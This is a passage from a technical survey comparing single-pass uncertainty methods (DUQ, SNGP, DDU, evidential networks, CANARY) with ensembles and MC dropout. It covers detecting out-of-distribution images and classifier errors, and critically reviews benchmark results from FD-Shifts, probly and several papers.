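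DUQ saves computation only at test time. On one GPU, an epoch (one pass through the training set) took 21 seconds for an ordinary network, 105 for five networks and 103 for DUQ. Without its penalty, which requires differentiating a gradient, DUQ took 27 seconds per epoch, so the penalty accounts for almost all the extra time. At test time DUQ was 25% slower than one ordinary network and about four times as fast as an ensemble of five.

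### SNGP: an approximate Gaussian process on top

A Gaussian process suits this purpose because its variance is small near the training examples and rises to a fixed maximum far from them. An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training image, which has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed an approximation called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

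1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation.
2. Convert its penultimate features h into 1,024 new features, φ = √(2/1024) · cos(−Wh + b), where W and b are random and stay fixed.
3. Compute the logits z from φ with an ordinary linear layer.
4. During the last epoch, build a matrix Σ for each class from Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over the training images and pᵢ is the probability the network gives that class.
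5. For a new image, compute the variance v = φᵀΣφ and use it to soften the prediction.

Two images with similar h also have similar φ, so Σ records which regions of feature space the training images covered. The variance v has the same form as the regression variance at the end of the previous section, with φ in place of h. The 2022 paper softens the prediction by using softmax(z / √(1 + πv/8)), which in effect gives each image its own temperature. With logits of 3 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.95 when v = 0 and 0.79 when v = 10. Far from the training data, the logits themselves also shrink towards zero, which pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities.

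The original experiments measured the area under the precision-recall curve. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, SNGP scored 0.990 and an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.964. Processing an image took 6.25 milliseconds with SNGP, 3.91 with an ordinary network and 38.1 with the ensemble. The 2022 paper repeated the tests with AUROC, using the MSP as the score.

| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
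|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

SNGP beat the ensemble when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, but lost when they were similar photographs of other classes. Combining the two approaches gave the best result in three of the four columns, so SNGP's use of distance and the ensemble's averaging seem to contribute different information. Gillis and Trappenberg count SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but note that it doesn't capture the epistemic uncertainty between separate solutions, which causes an ensemble's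 members to disagree.

In the 2020 experiments, removing spectral normalisation, the part meant to prevent collapse, nearly doubled the calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 0.090 to 0.175. In 2022, removing it raised the error only from 0.099 to 0.100, so most of the benefit apparently comes from the output layer.

The 2022 paper also reports results for SNGP with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SNGP's ECE was 0.013, compared with 0.017 for the ensemble and 0.032 for an ordinary network. Some of this gain may come from rescaling, because the method tunes the size of v on held-out images, much as temperature scaling does. The ensemble was still more accurate than SNGP (77.9% against 76.1%) and had a better log-likelihood.

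### DDU: one signal for novelty, another for ambiguity

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network with well-behaved features needs special output layers. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax classifier.

1. Train an ordinary residual network with spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training images through it once and compute the mean and covariance of the features for each class.
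3. For a new image, compute the density q(h) = Σ_c q(c) q(h | c), where q(c) is the share of training images in class c and q(h | c) is a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance.
4. Treat a low density as epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

The density resembles the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, except that each class has its own covariance, so storage grows with the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a thousand covariance matrices take about 17 GB, compared with 17 MB for a single shared one. ImageNet also has only about 1,280 training images per class, too few to determine a covariance over 2,048 features without further assumptions.

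Mukhoti and colleagues argue against using softmax entropy to measure both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble gives two images the same total entropy, but its members disagree more about one of them. Total entropy is the members' average entropy plus the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, so their average entropy must be lower on the image they disagree about more. At least one member is therefore more confident about the image that the ensemble knows less about, and its softmax entropy alone would rank the two images in the wrong order.

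They tested the separation with active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses images for a person to label. The pool contained 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, whose labels teach the network little. When the program used softmax entropy to choose, accuracy peaked at about 50% because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. With DDU's density, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. The mutual information of a three-network ensemble also worked well, but the ensemble's entropy did worse than DDU.

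For unfamiliar images, the paper reports these AUROCs. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.830 |

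DDU roughly matched the ensemble. DUQ and SNGP did worse than an ordinary network at detecting house numbers, although each had beaten one in its inventors' own tests. The ensembles' AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN also varied, from 0.933 in the DUQ paper to 0.947 in the 2022 SNGP paper and 0.977 in this comparison. The three papers used different networks, ensemble sizes and scores, so a lead of one or two hundredths in any of them is weak evidence that one design is better.

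In a larger-scale test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, whose images fool trained networks. All the methods scored close to chance. With ResNet-50, DDU scored 0.594, while an ensemble of three networks scored 0.555 using mutual information and 0.512 using entropy. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 0.517, while the ensemble scored 0.566 using mutual information.

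### Evidential networks

Like the Dirichlet student described earlier, an evidential network outputs the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, but it learns them from labels instead of an ensemble's predictions. Its predicted probability for class k is αₖ divided by the sum of the parameters. For the same predicted probabilities, a larger sum means a narrower distribution and less mutual information, so one pass produces numbers for both kinds of uncertainty.

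The difficulty is in the training. A label shows which class an image belongs to, but not how uncertain the network ought to be, so the inventors of these methods had to make up a target. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several losses with different justifications amount to fitting the same one. With the usual settings, the best possible network outputs

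αₖ = 1 + ν · p(k | x)

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for image x and ν is a constant chosen before training. The number of training images doesn't appear. Take an image whose true class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose the training data are unlimited.

| ν | Network's output | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (9, 3) | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 100 | (81, 21) | 0.504 | 0.005 |

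With unlimited data, the epistemic uncertainty should be zero and the aleatoric uncertainty 0.500. Instead, both depend on ν, and the mutual information changes eightfold. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose but the supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues build on similar objections from Bengs and co-authors, who argued that the learned uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data and that a proper scoring rule for learning such distributions may not exist. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the learned uncertainty with a reference distribution and found them inconsistent.

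Evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training, which drives the sum of the parameters up to about ν on familiar images but often leaves it lower on others. If the parameters are the exponentials of the logits, this sum is exp(−E), where E is the energy score, so the network is in effect trained as an energy-based detector. In their CIFAR-10 tests, raising ν always improved detection. Raising ν is a reasonable way to tune a detector, but it is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

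As a remedy, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The training target now depends on the data, and the resulting network was among the best methods at both OOD detection and error detection, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction takes one pass, but training still requires the whole ensemble.

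### Converting a finished network

Evidential training normally starts from scratch. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a post-hoc version that leaves the classifier frozen. A small added network reads the penultimate features and outputs a distribution over a positive scaling factor for the image. The method draws 20 factors, multiplies the logits by each one, converts the results into Dirichlet parameters and averages the predictions. Only the scaling and conversion are repeated, so the extra computation is slight. A positive factor can't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

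Chun and colleagues compared the method with an ensemble of three and MC dropout with 20 passes, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for the MSP, with correct predictions or familiar images as the positive group.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct / wrong | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential transformation | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
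| Ensemble of three | 90.7% | 98.9% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| MC dropout | 87.1% | 95.7% | 68.4% | 74.1% |

The new method clearly beat MC dropout. Its lead over the ensemble is small, and their confidence intervals overlap in all three columns.

On ImageNet, the new method's reported area for separating correct from wrong predictions was 88.0%, against 38.6% for the ensemble, but the ensemble was a weak baseline. All methods had to adapt on the same 10,000 images, about ten per class, and the ensemble's accuracy was only 27%, against 80% for the frozen classifier. Random scores get an area equal to the share of correct predictions, so they would have given 80% for the new method and 27% for the ensemble. The comparison shows that retraining a whole network on so few images is a bad idea, but it is not evidence about an ensemble of properly trained networks. A single constant scaling factor separated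 correct from wrong ImageNet predictions slightly better than the new method, though it was much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

### What happened on corrupted images

Most of these papers judged their designs by OOD detection, but Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the scores could separate right from wrong predictions as image quality deteriorated. They call this calibration, but it is failure detection in the sense used here. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They also tested segmentation on corrupted street photographs and on a driving simulator with changing daylight and rain, scoring every pixel as a separate prediction. The table gives the AUROCs.

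| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |

MC dropout or the deep ensemble came first in every column. SNGP was the best of the single-pass designs and beat softmax entropy on three of the four datasets. DDU did worse than softmax entropy on all four, and in the simulator its score was slightly worse than guessing. PostNet, an evidential network that derives its Dirichlet parameters from feature densities, roughly matched softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 (0.784) and fell below it on CIFAR-100 (0.743). These AUROCs come from different classifiers, so small gaps mean little, but DDU's classifier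 was about as accurate as the ordinary one.

DUQ has no results in three of the columns because its training failed on CIFAR-100 and on segmentation. Postels and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to the centroids, which become noisy when each class has only a few hundred images. Mukhoti and colleagues also failed to train DUQ on CIFAR-100. The 2022 SNGP paper left DUQ out of its ImageNet tests because methods like it restricted the network too much and lowered its accuracy.

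Stronger regularisation didn't reliably help either. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the gradient penalty and of spectral normalisation on rotated MNIST digits, and found no clear positive link between the strength of either and the quality of the ranking. They suspect the problem is that both methods rely on pixel-based distance, which means little for images.

They attribute DDU's poor results to its use of a density in feature space, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The features contain much that has no bearing on whether the label is right, whereas SNGP computes its score from the class probabilities. The test was somewhat unfair to DDU, because it used only the density and left out the softmax entropy that Mukhoti and colleagues intended for ambiguous images. But DDU doesn't specify how to combine the two numbers into one ranking, which a system needs in order to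 decide which images to send to a person.

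## Which scores best detect a classifier's own errors?

Researchers have often proposed scores for catching a classifier's mistakes and then tested them on OOD detection instead. In most benchmarks of error detection itself, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a single network is hard to beat. Deep ensembles do somewhat better, partly because they make fewer mistakes. Distances in feature space usually do badly alone but can slightly improve on MSP when combined with it.

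### The FD-Shifts benchmark

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues argued that researchers in misclassification detection, selective prediction, predictive uncertainty and OOD detection were working on the same problem without comparing results. Each field had its own measures and baselines, and only the OOD studies regularly tested unfamiliar images. As a result, nobody had compared ConfidNet with two similar methods for learning a confidence score.

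Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, scores every method by AURC. It uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers, photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON) and a regrouped part of ImageNet (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, it has four kinds of shift, though most datasets come with only some of them:

- corruption, such as blur or noise, at five strengths
- new varieties of the known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of animal or tissue from another hospital
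- new classes that resemble the known ones
- new classes that look nothing like the known ones, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles

In the tests with new classes, the benchmark leaves out misclassified images from familiar classes, so the result depends on how well a score detects images from the new ones.

Jaeger and colleagues tested convolutional networks (CNNs) up to the size of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet. MC dropout used 50 passes per image. The table gives some of the AURC values, multiplied by 1,000. The last column is for networks trained on house numbers and tested on both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

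| Network and score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, shifted | SVHN with new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MSP | 70.2 | 289 | 10.1 | 143 | 55.1 |
| CNN, MC dropout | 67.0 | 269 | 6.93 | 151 | 54.1 |
| CNN, maximum logit | 87.6 | 312 | 10.1 | 143 | 52.2 |
| CNN, ConfidNet | 72.7 | 290 | 5.04 | 132 | 55.4 |
| Transformer, MSP | 14.2 | 69.0 | 0.09 | 62.5 | 52.7 |
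| Transformer, MC dropout | 13.7 | 91.1 | 0.05 | 304 | 52.4 |
| Transformer, maximum logit | 23.5 | 79.0 | 0.13 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 83.4 | 1.23 | 95.1 | 48.8 |

No method beat the softmax baselines across all the tests. The baselines had the best AURC, or close to it, on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. They include both the MSP of a single pass and the MSP of MC dropout's prediction averaged over 50 passes, so the finding doesn't mean that one pass is as good as 50. MC dropout's AURC was slightly better than the single pass's with CNNs on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 70.2), but far worse with the transformer on tissue from another hospital (304 against 62.5).

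The other scores did well only in some tests. ConfidNet beat MSP on tissue images, but its AURC on the wildlife photographs was worse, at 143 against 62.3. The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance detected CIFAR photographs among house numbers well, which is close to their intended task, but were mostly worse than MSP elsewhere. On CAMELYON, the transformers scored by MSP and by Mahalanobis distance were equally accurate, so their AUROCs can be compared. MSP had an AUROC of 0.981 on ordinary images and 0.786 on shifted ones, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.779 and 0.682.

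Disagreement between dropout passes didn't help either. On CIFAR-100, ranking the CNN's predictions by mutual information gave an AURC of 76.9, clearly worse than the 67.0 from ranking them by the MSP of the same 50 passes.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* reached a similar conclusion in the same year. It compared nine confidence scores on six binary and multi-class medical imaging datasets and found none that consistently beat softmax. Methods that improved calibration or OOD detection did not necessarily improve error detection. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the evidence on shifts comes from FD-Shifts.

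FD-Shifts shows that a new single-pass score should be compared with MSP. It included no deep ensembles, so it does not show how either score compares with them.

### When rounding spoils the baseline

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many MSP baselines were weaker than they should have been. When they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, MSP's ranking became much worse. Rounding turned probabilities very close to 1 into exactly 1, so all the images affected were tied.

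In the usual 32-bit format, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for two classes also rounds to 1 once the logits differ by about 17. Images with logit differences of 18 and 30 therefore get the same confidence, although the network separates the classes much more clearly on the second image. In 64-bit format, the limit is about 37.

More confident networks produce more tied scores because their maximum softmax probability (MSP) rounds to 1 for more images. In 32-bit format, the transformer's MSP rounded to 1 for 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Switching to 64-bit raised its AUROC for failure detection from 0.859 to 0.949 and cut its AURC from 3.48 to 0.95. On BREEDS, the AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.944. The CNN had ties on only 1.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC stayed at 0.937.

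Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first, prevents these ties. Without either step, a new score may appear better only because it avoids the ties. The risk is greatest for accurate modern networks, which are confident on nearly every image.

### Ensembles in the probly benchmark

The much newer benchmark by Hofman and colleagues does include deep ensembles. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and averaged the results over three runs. They measured selective prediction by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the accuracy on accepted images averaged over all rejection rates. This is nearly one minus the AURC, so higher is better.

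For OOD detection, they report AUROC on two groups of images. The "near" group contains objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but don't belong to them, and the "far" group contains textures and photographs of wild plants and animals.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
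| MC dropout, 100 passes | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Last-layer ensemble of ten | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper, same ten networks | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

One minus the selective-prediction area gives the average error rate among accepted images, which was 7.3% for the single network, 7.9% for MC dropout and 6.5% for the deep ensemble. The ensemble of ten networks therefore reduced the single network's error rate by about 11%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's relative reduction was larger, from 0.7% to 0.3%, and MC dropout again did worse than the single network, at 1.0%.

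The ensemble's advantage was much larger on far OOD images (AUROC 0.820 against 0.779) than on near ones (0.783 against 0.777). Engineers therefore shouldn't expect ensembles to help as much with catching ordinary mistakes, or with detecting unfamiliar objects that look much like the known ones, as they do with detecting far OOD images.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks and records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class. Many distributions fit within these limits, and the wrapper measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ensemble's AUROC for far OOD images from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training, but it did not improve selective prediction.

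Both baselines may have been weaker than necessary. All ten ImageNet networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Networks with different starting weights usually disagree more, so ten networks trained from scratch might have done better. MC dropout used a fixed rate of 0.5 in an architecture that normally has no dropout.

### What the benchmark says about internal signals

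DDU has no single score for total uncertainty, so Hofman and colleagues used its softmax entropy for selective prediction. DDU's 0.928 in the table therefore reflects softmax entropy rather than feature density. It shows that a network trained with spectral normalisation ranks its errors about as well as an ordinary one when both are scored from their outputs.

The density appears in the OOD results, where it was unreliable. On ImageNet, it beat the single network on far OOD images but did much worse on near ones (0.681 against 0.777). On CIFAR-10, it was about as good as the deep ensemble's mutual information, scoring 0.899 against 0.901 on near OOD images and 0.935 against 0.928 on far ones.

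Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to anyone who needs one method for every task, and DDU to those who need to save computation. Using DDU to detect a classifier's errors means using softmax entropy, which any trained classifier already provides.

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer ensemble's mutual information detected unfamiliar images no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 for both groups), probably because the ensemble's heads all use the same features.

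The choice of uncertainty measure can matter as much as the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues reran the tests with other measures in place of entropy and describe them as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction. On ImageNet, this holds for the deep ensemble, whose AURC was 6.55% with entropy and 6.76% with the MSP of the averaged prediction, but not for the last-layer ensemble, whose AURC was 9.80% with entropy and 7.52% with MSP. The last-layer ensemble looked much worse than a single network when scored with entropy, but about the same when scored with MSP.

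The measures differed more for OOD detection. One measure of disagreement is zero whenever all members choose the same class, even if their predicted probabilities differ. On NINCO, a near OOD dataset, using this measure lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.849 to 0.780 and BatchEnsemble's from 0.818 to 0.550.

### Adding a feature distance to MSP

If a feature distance and MSP miss different errors, combining them should work better than using either alone. CANARY, a method by Shin and Kim, combines the two for an already trained classifier.

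1. Collect the penultimate features of the training images that the classifier gets right.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them from every feature vector. What remains is the residual, which has 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance to a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that had a larger distance. Convert the MSP to a percentile s_m in the same way, as the share that had a lower MSP.
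5. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

With w = 0.7, CANARY can rank two images differently from MSP. Suppose the first image has s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.02, so its MSP is unremarkable but its features are unusual for the predicted class, and the second has s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.6. Their combined scores are −1.82 and −1.00, so CANARY ranks the second image as more trustworthy even though its MSP is lower. With w = 0.95, the scores are −1.07 and −1.17, and the ranking matches that of MSP.

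Shin and Kim tested the method on 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet, on ImageNet-A (photographs that fool trained networks) and on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions). The table gives the average e-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, followed by the AUROC.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.2 / 0.8537 | 61.4 / 0.8531 | 87.5 / 0.8318 |
| Energy | 97.6 / 0.7739 | 112.4 / 0.7601 | 182.4 / 0.6746 |
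| Mahalanobis | 320.1 / 0.4231 | 77.6 / 0.8070 | 109.7 / 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbour | 270.5 / 0.4939 | 247.1 / 0.5251 | 193.8 / 0.6837 |
| ViM | 128.8 / 0.7069 | 94.0 / 0.7761 | 123.3 / 0.7538 |
| CANARY | 57.8 / 0.8545 | 56.9 / 0.8576 | 78.0 / 0.8406 |

Used alone, the feature distances, including CANARY's own, did much worse than MSP. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance ranked errors worse than guessing would. In Shin and Kim's tests, CANARY's distance alone had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77, depending on the network.

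Combining CANARY with MSP lowered e-AURC only slightly on ViT-B/16, from 58.2 to 57.8, but more on EfficientNet-B4, from 87.5 to 78.0. Across five networks and 385 tests, CANARY matched or beat MSP by e-AURC in 382, and its losses in the other three were negligible. The gains were larger for networks whose MSP ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images. The same was true of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, where the version with the better MSP gained 0.0008 in AUROC and the other gained 0.0042. An engineer can therefore estimate from ordinary validation images alone whether CANARY is worth adding.

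It takes only about 50 microseconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 4080. It can't detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, as with the class B image at the mean of class A in the earlier example.

### Why a good distance can add so little

Shin and Kim looked for information in feature distances that MSP doesn't already contain. They varied which directions they removed from the features, how they measured distance, and which training images they used for comparison. On ViT-B/16, the largest difference came from comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes, which raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with MSP, this gain shrank to about 0.2 points.

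They explain that MSP already reflects how clearly an image belongs to its predicted class, so a distance that measures the same thing is redundant. A score's own AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much it can add to MSP. Comparison with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A. When they used all classes instead, the combined score's gain over MSP shrank, and on ViT-B/16 the combined score did worse than MSP.

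They are less convincing when they argue that only the residual, the feature variation outside the main directions, can add to MSP. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the combined score's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. A distance in the full feature space worked about as well, so the method's success doesn't seem to depend on removing directions.

Although CANARY did better on average, another internal score, fDBD, beat it on ImageNet-R with all five networks. fDBD uses the distance between an image's features and the class boundaries. With ConvNeXt-B, its e-AURC was 78.7, against 91.8 for CANARY and 109.3 for MSP. It lost overall because 75 of the 77 test sets were artificial corruptions. Someone who expects drawings rather than blur might reasonably prefer fDBD, but it is riskier because its AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of MSP in other tests.

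Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 post-hoc scores that each use a single network, but not with deep ensembles or MC dropout, so their study doesn't show whether CANARY can replace methods that need several passes. CANARY's average gain in AUROC was less than 0.01. Postels and colleagues found that a deep ensemble gained between 0.06 and 0.07 over softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR images. The two studies used different datasets and classifiers, but the size of the gap is a reason not to assume that CANARY would match a deep ensemble.

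### A monitor that reads several layers

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports a much larger gain from internal signals. The idea is that a misclassified image disturbs how activations change from layer to layer, even if the final output looks confident.

The monitor takes activations from five points in a frozen ResNet-50 and summarises each set in 112 numbers. Of these, 64 come from a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations vary at each frequency; 32 come from wavelets, which pick out patterns of different sizes; and 16 are simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five summaries in order and estimates the probability of an error. It trains first on ordinary mistakes, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally on adversarial images.

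On CIFAR-10, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.790. Among the baselines, MSP scored 0.505, MC dropout with ten passes scored 0.511 and an ensemble of three networks scored 0.502.

These baselines aren't credible. The ResNet-50 was right on 94% of images, and in FD-Shifts, a CNN with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.937 using MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found 0.93 on the same dataset years earlier. An MSP that ranks errors no better than chance suggests a fault in the experiment. Arunan attributes the low figures to errors on familiar images being hard to detect, but MSP has repeatedly done well on that task.

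Training was also very unstable, which the average does not show. The three random seeds gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962. Only the best would beat an MSP baseline of 0.937, and one was no better than chance. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the monitor was close to chance (0.519).

Another concern is that the monitor learned from mistakes in the validation set, and the reported AUROCs measure how well it detects mistakes in that same set. Unless the training and test images were kept separate, the monitor could have memorised some of the errors it later had to detect. At 94% accuracy, 10,000 images contain only about 600 errors, and a monitor with 1.3 million parameters has ample capacity to memorise them.

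There is also little evidence that the monitor's spectral part helps. The average change in frequency content between layers was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, this difference alone gives an AUROC of about 0.54. Removing the Fourier features raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958. Other methods that read several layers may still be useful, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer one to MSP or an ensemble.

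### Better accuracy or better ranking?

A method can reduce the number of errors a user accepts by making the classifier more accurate or by more reliably ranking errors above correct predictions in uncertainty. CANARY leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so its whole gain comes from better ranking. MC dropout and deep ensembles usually improve both accuracy and ranking, and AURC measures the combined effect.

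FD-Shifts reports accuracy and AUROC separately, which helps show whether a lower AURC comes from a better classifier or a better confidence score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MC dropout lowered the CNN's AURC from 93.0 to 81.4. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.0%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.865 to 0.866, so almost all the benefit came from a better classifier.

ConfidNet and MC dropout on CIFAR-100 differ in both respects:

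| CNN on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.1% | 0.874 | 70.2 |
| MC dropout | 75.5% | 0.875 | 67.0 |
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 72.7 |

ConfidNet ranked its classifier's errors best, but that classifier made more errors, and ConfidNet's AURC was the worst of the three methods. Its classifier was trained with dropout, whereas the MSP classifier was not. MC dropout reached 75.5% accuracy by averaging 50 passes, so the averaging seems to have done little more than recover the accuracy lost by training with dropout.

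The AUGRC formula from the first section shows what went wrong with MC dropout on the shifted tissue images, where its AURC was 304. The transformer scored by MSP had an accuracy of 83.4% and an AUROC of 0.786. With MC dropout, these were 60.5% and 0.644. Putting the averages into the formula gives these rough values, multiplied by 1,000:

| Accuracy from | Ranking from | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP network | MSP network | 43 |
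| MSP network | MC dropout | 63 |
| MC dropout | MSP network | 129 |
| MC dropout | MC dropout | 163 |

Worse ranking alone would have raised the AUGRC by 20, and worse accuracy alone by 86. The two networks were also trained differently, because Jaeger and colleagues chose the settings using familiar images, and the MC dropout network got dropout and three times the other's learning rate. Both networks were right on 99.6% of familiar images, so the collapse could not have been predicted from their accuracy there. The 304 therefore mostly reflects how the two training runs carried over to another hospital, and is weak evidence that averaging over dropout masks harms the ranking.

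The deep ensemble's lead in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues could also come entirely from accuracy. If the single network is right on 80% of ImageNet images, its average error rate of 7.3% corresponds to a normalised e-AURC of 0.29, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. An ensemble with the same normalised e-AURC that was right on 81.8% of images would have an average error rate of 6.5%, which matches the deep ensemble's result. The 2022 SNGP paper found an accuracy gain of that size with the same architecture. The 80% is an assumption, so this doesn't prove that the ranking stayed the same.

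The results of their active-learning test have a similar explanation. On CIFAR-10, a single network averaged 79.4% accuracy with randomly selected images and 81.5% with images whose top two predicted classes were nearly tied. A deep ensemble reached 84.3% with images selected by its own uncertainty. But ensembles with randomly selected images also reached 81.5%, so averaging the predictions accounts for roughly two of the five points gained over the single network with random selection.

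A fairer test would keep one network's labels fixed and use the other networks only to score those labels, so that every score is tested on the same errors. In the earlier skin example, the third network classified the lesion as a mole with a probability of 0.7, while the average probability across all three networks was 0.4. If the third network is the classifier, one can compare its own 0.7, the ensemble's 0.4 and a distance in its feature space as scores for the label "mole". Repeating the test with the ensemble's own labels would show how much its higher accuracy adds.

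## Do these scores measure epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers use mutual information, feature density and the outputs of evidential networks to measure epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary datasets contain no true value to compare these scores with, so researchers usually test how well the scores detect errors or unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, OOD) images. Datasets in which many people labelled each image now allow a more direct test, which ranks the methods very differently from OOD detection.

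### Regret

A prediction's regret is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for the same image. The best possible prediction uses the true label probabilities p. Its own loss is the aleatoric part, which no model can avoid. If the model outputs q and the loss is the log loss, the regret is

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

This is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

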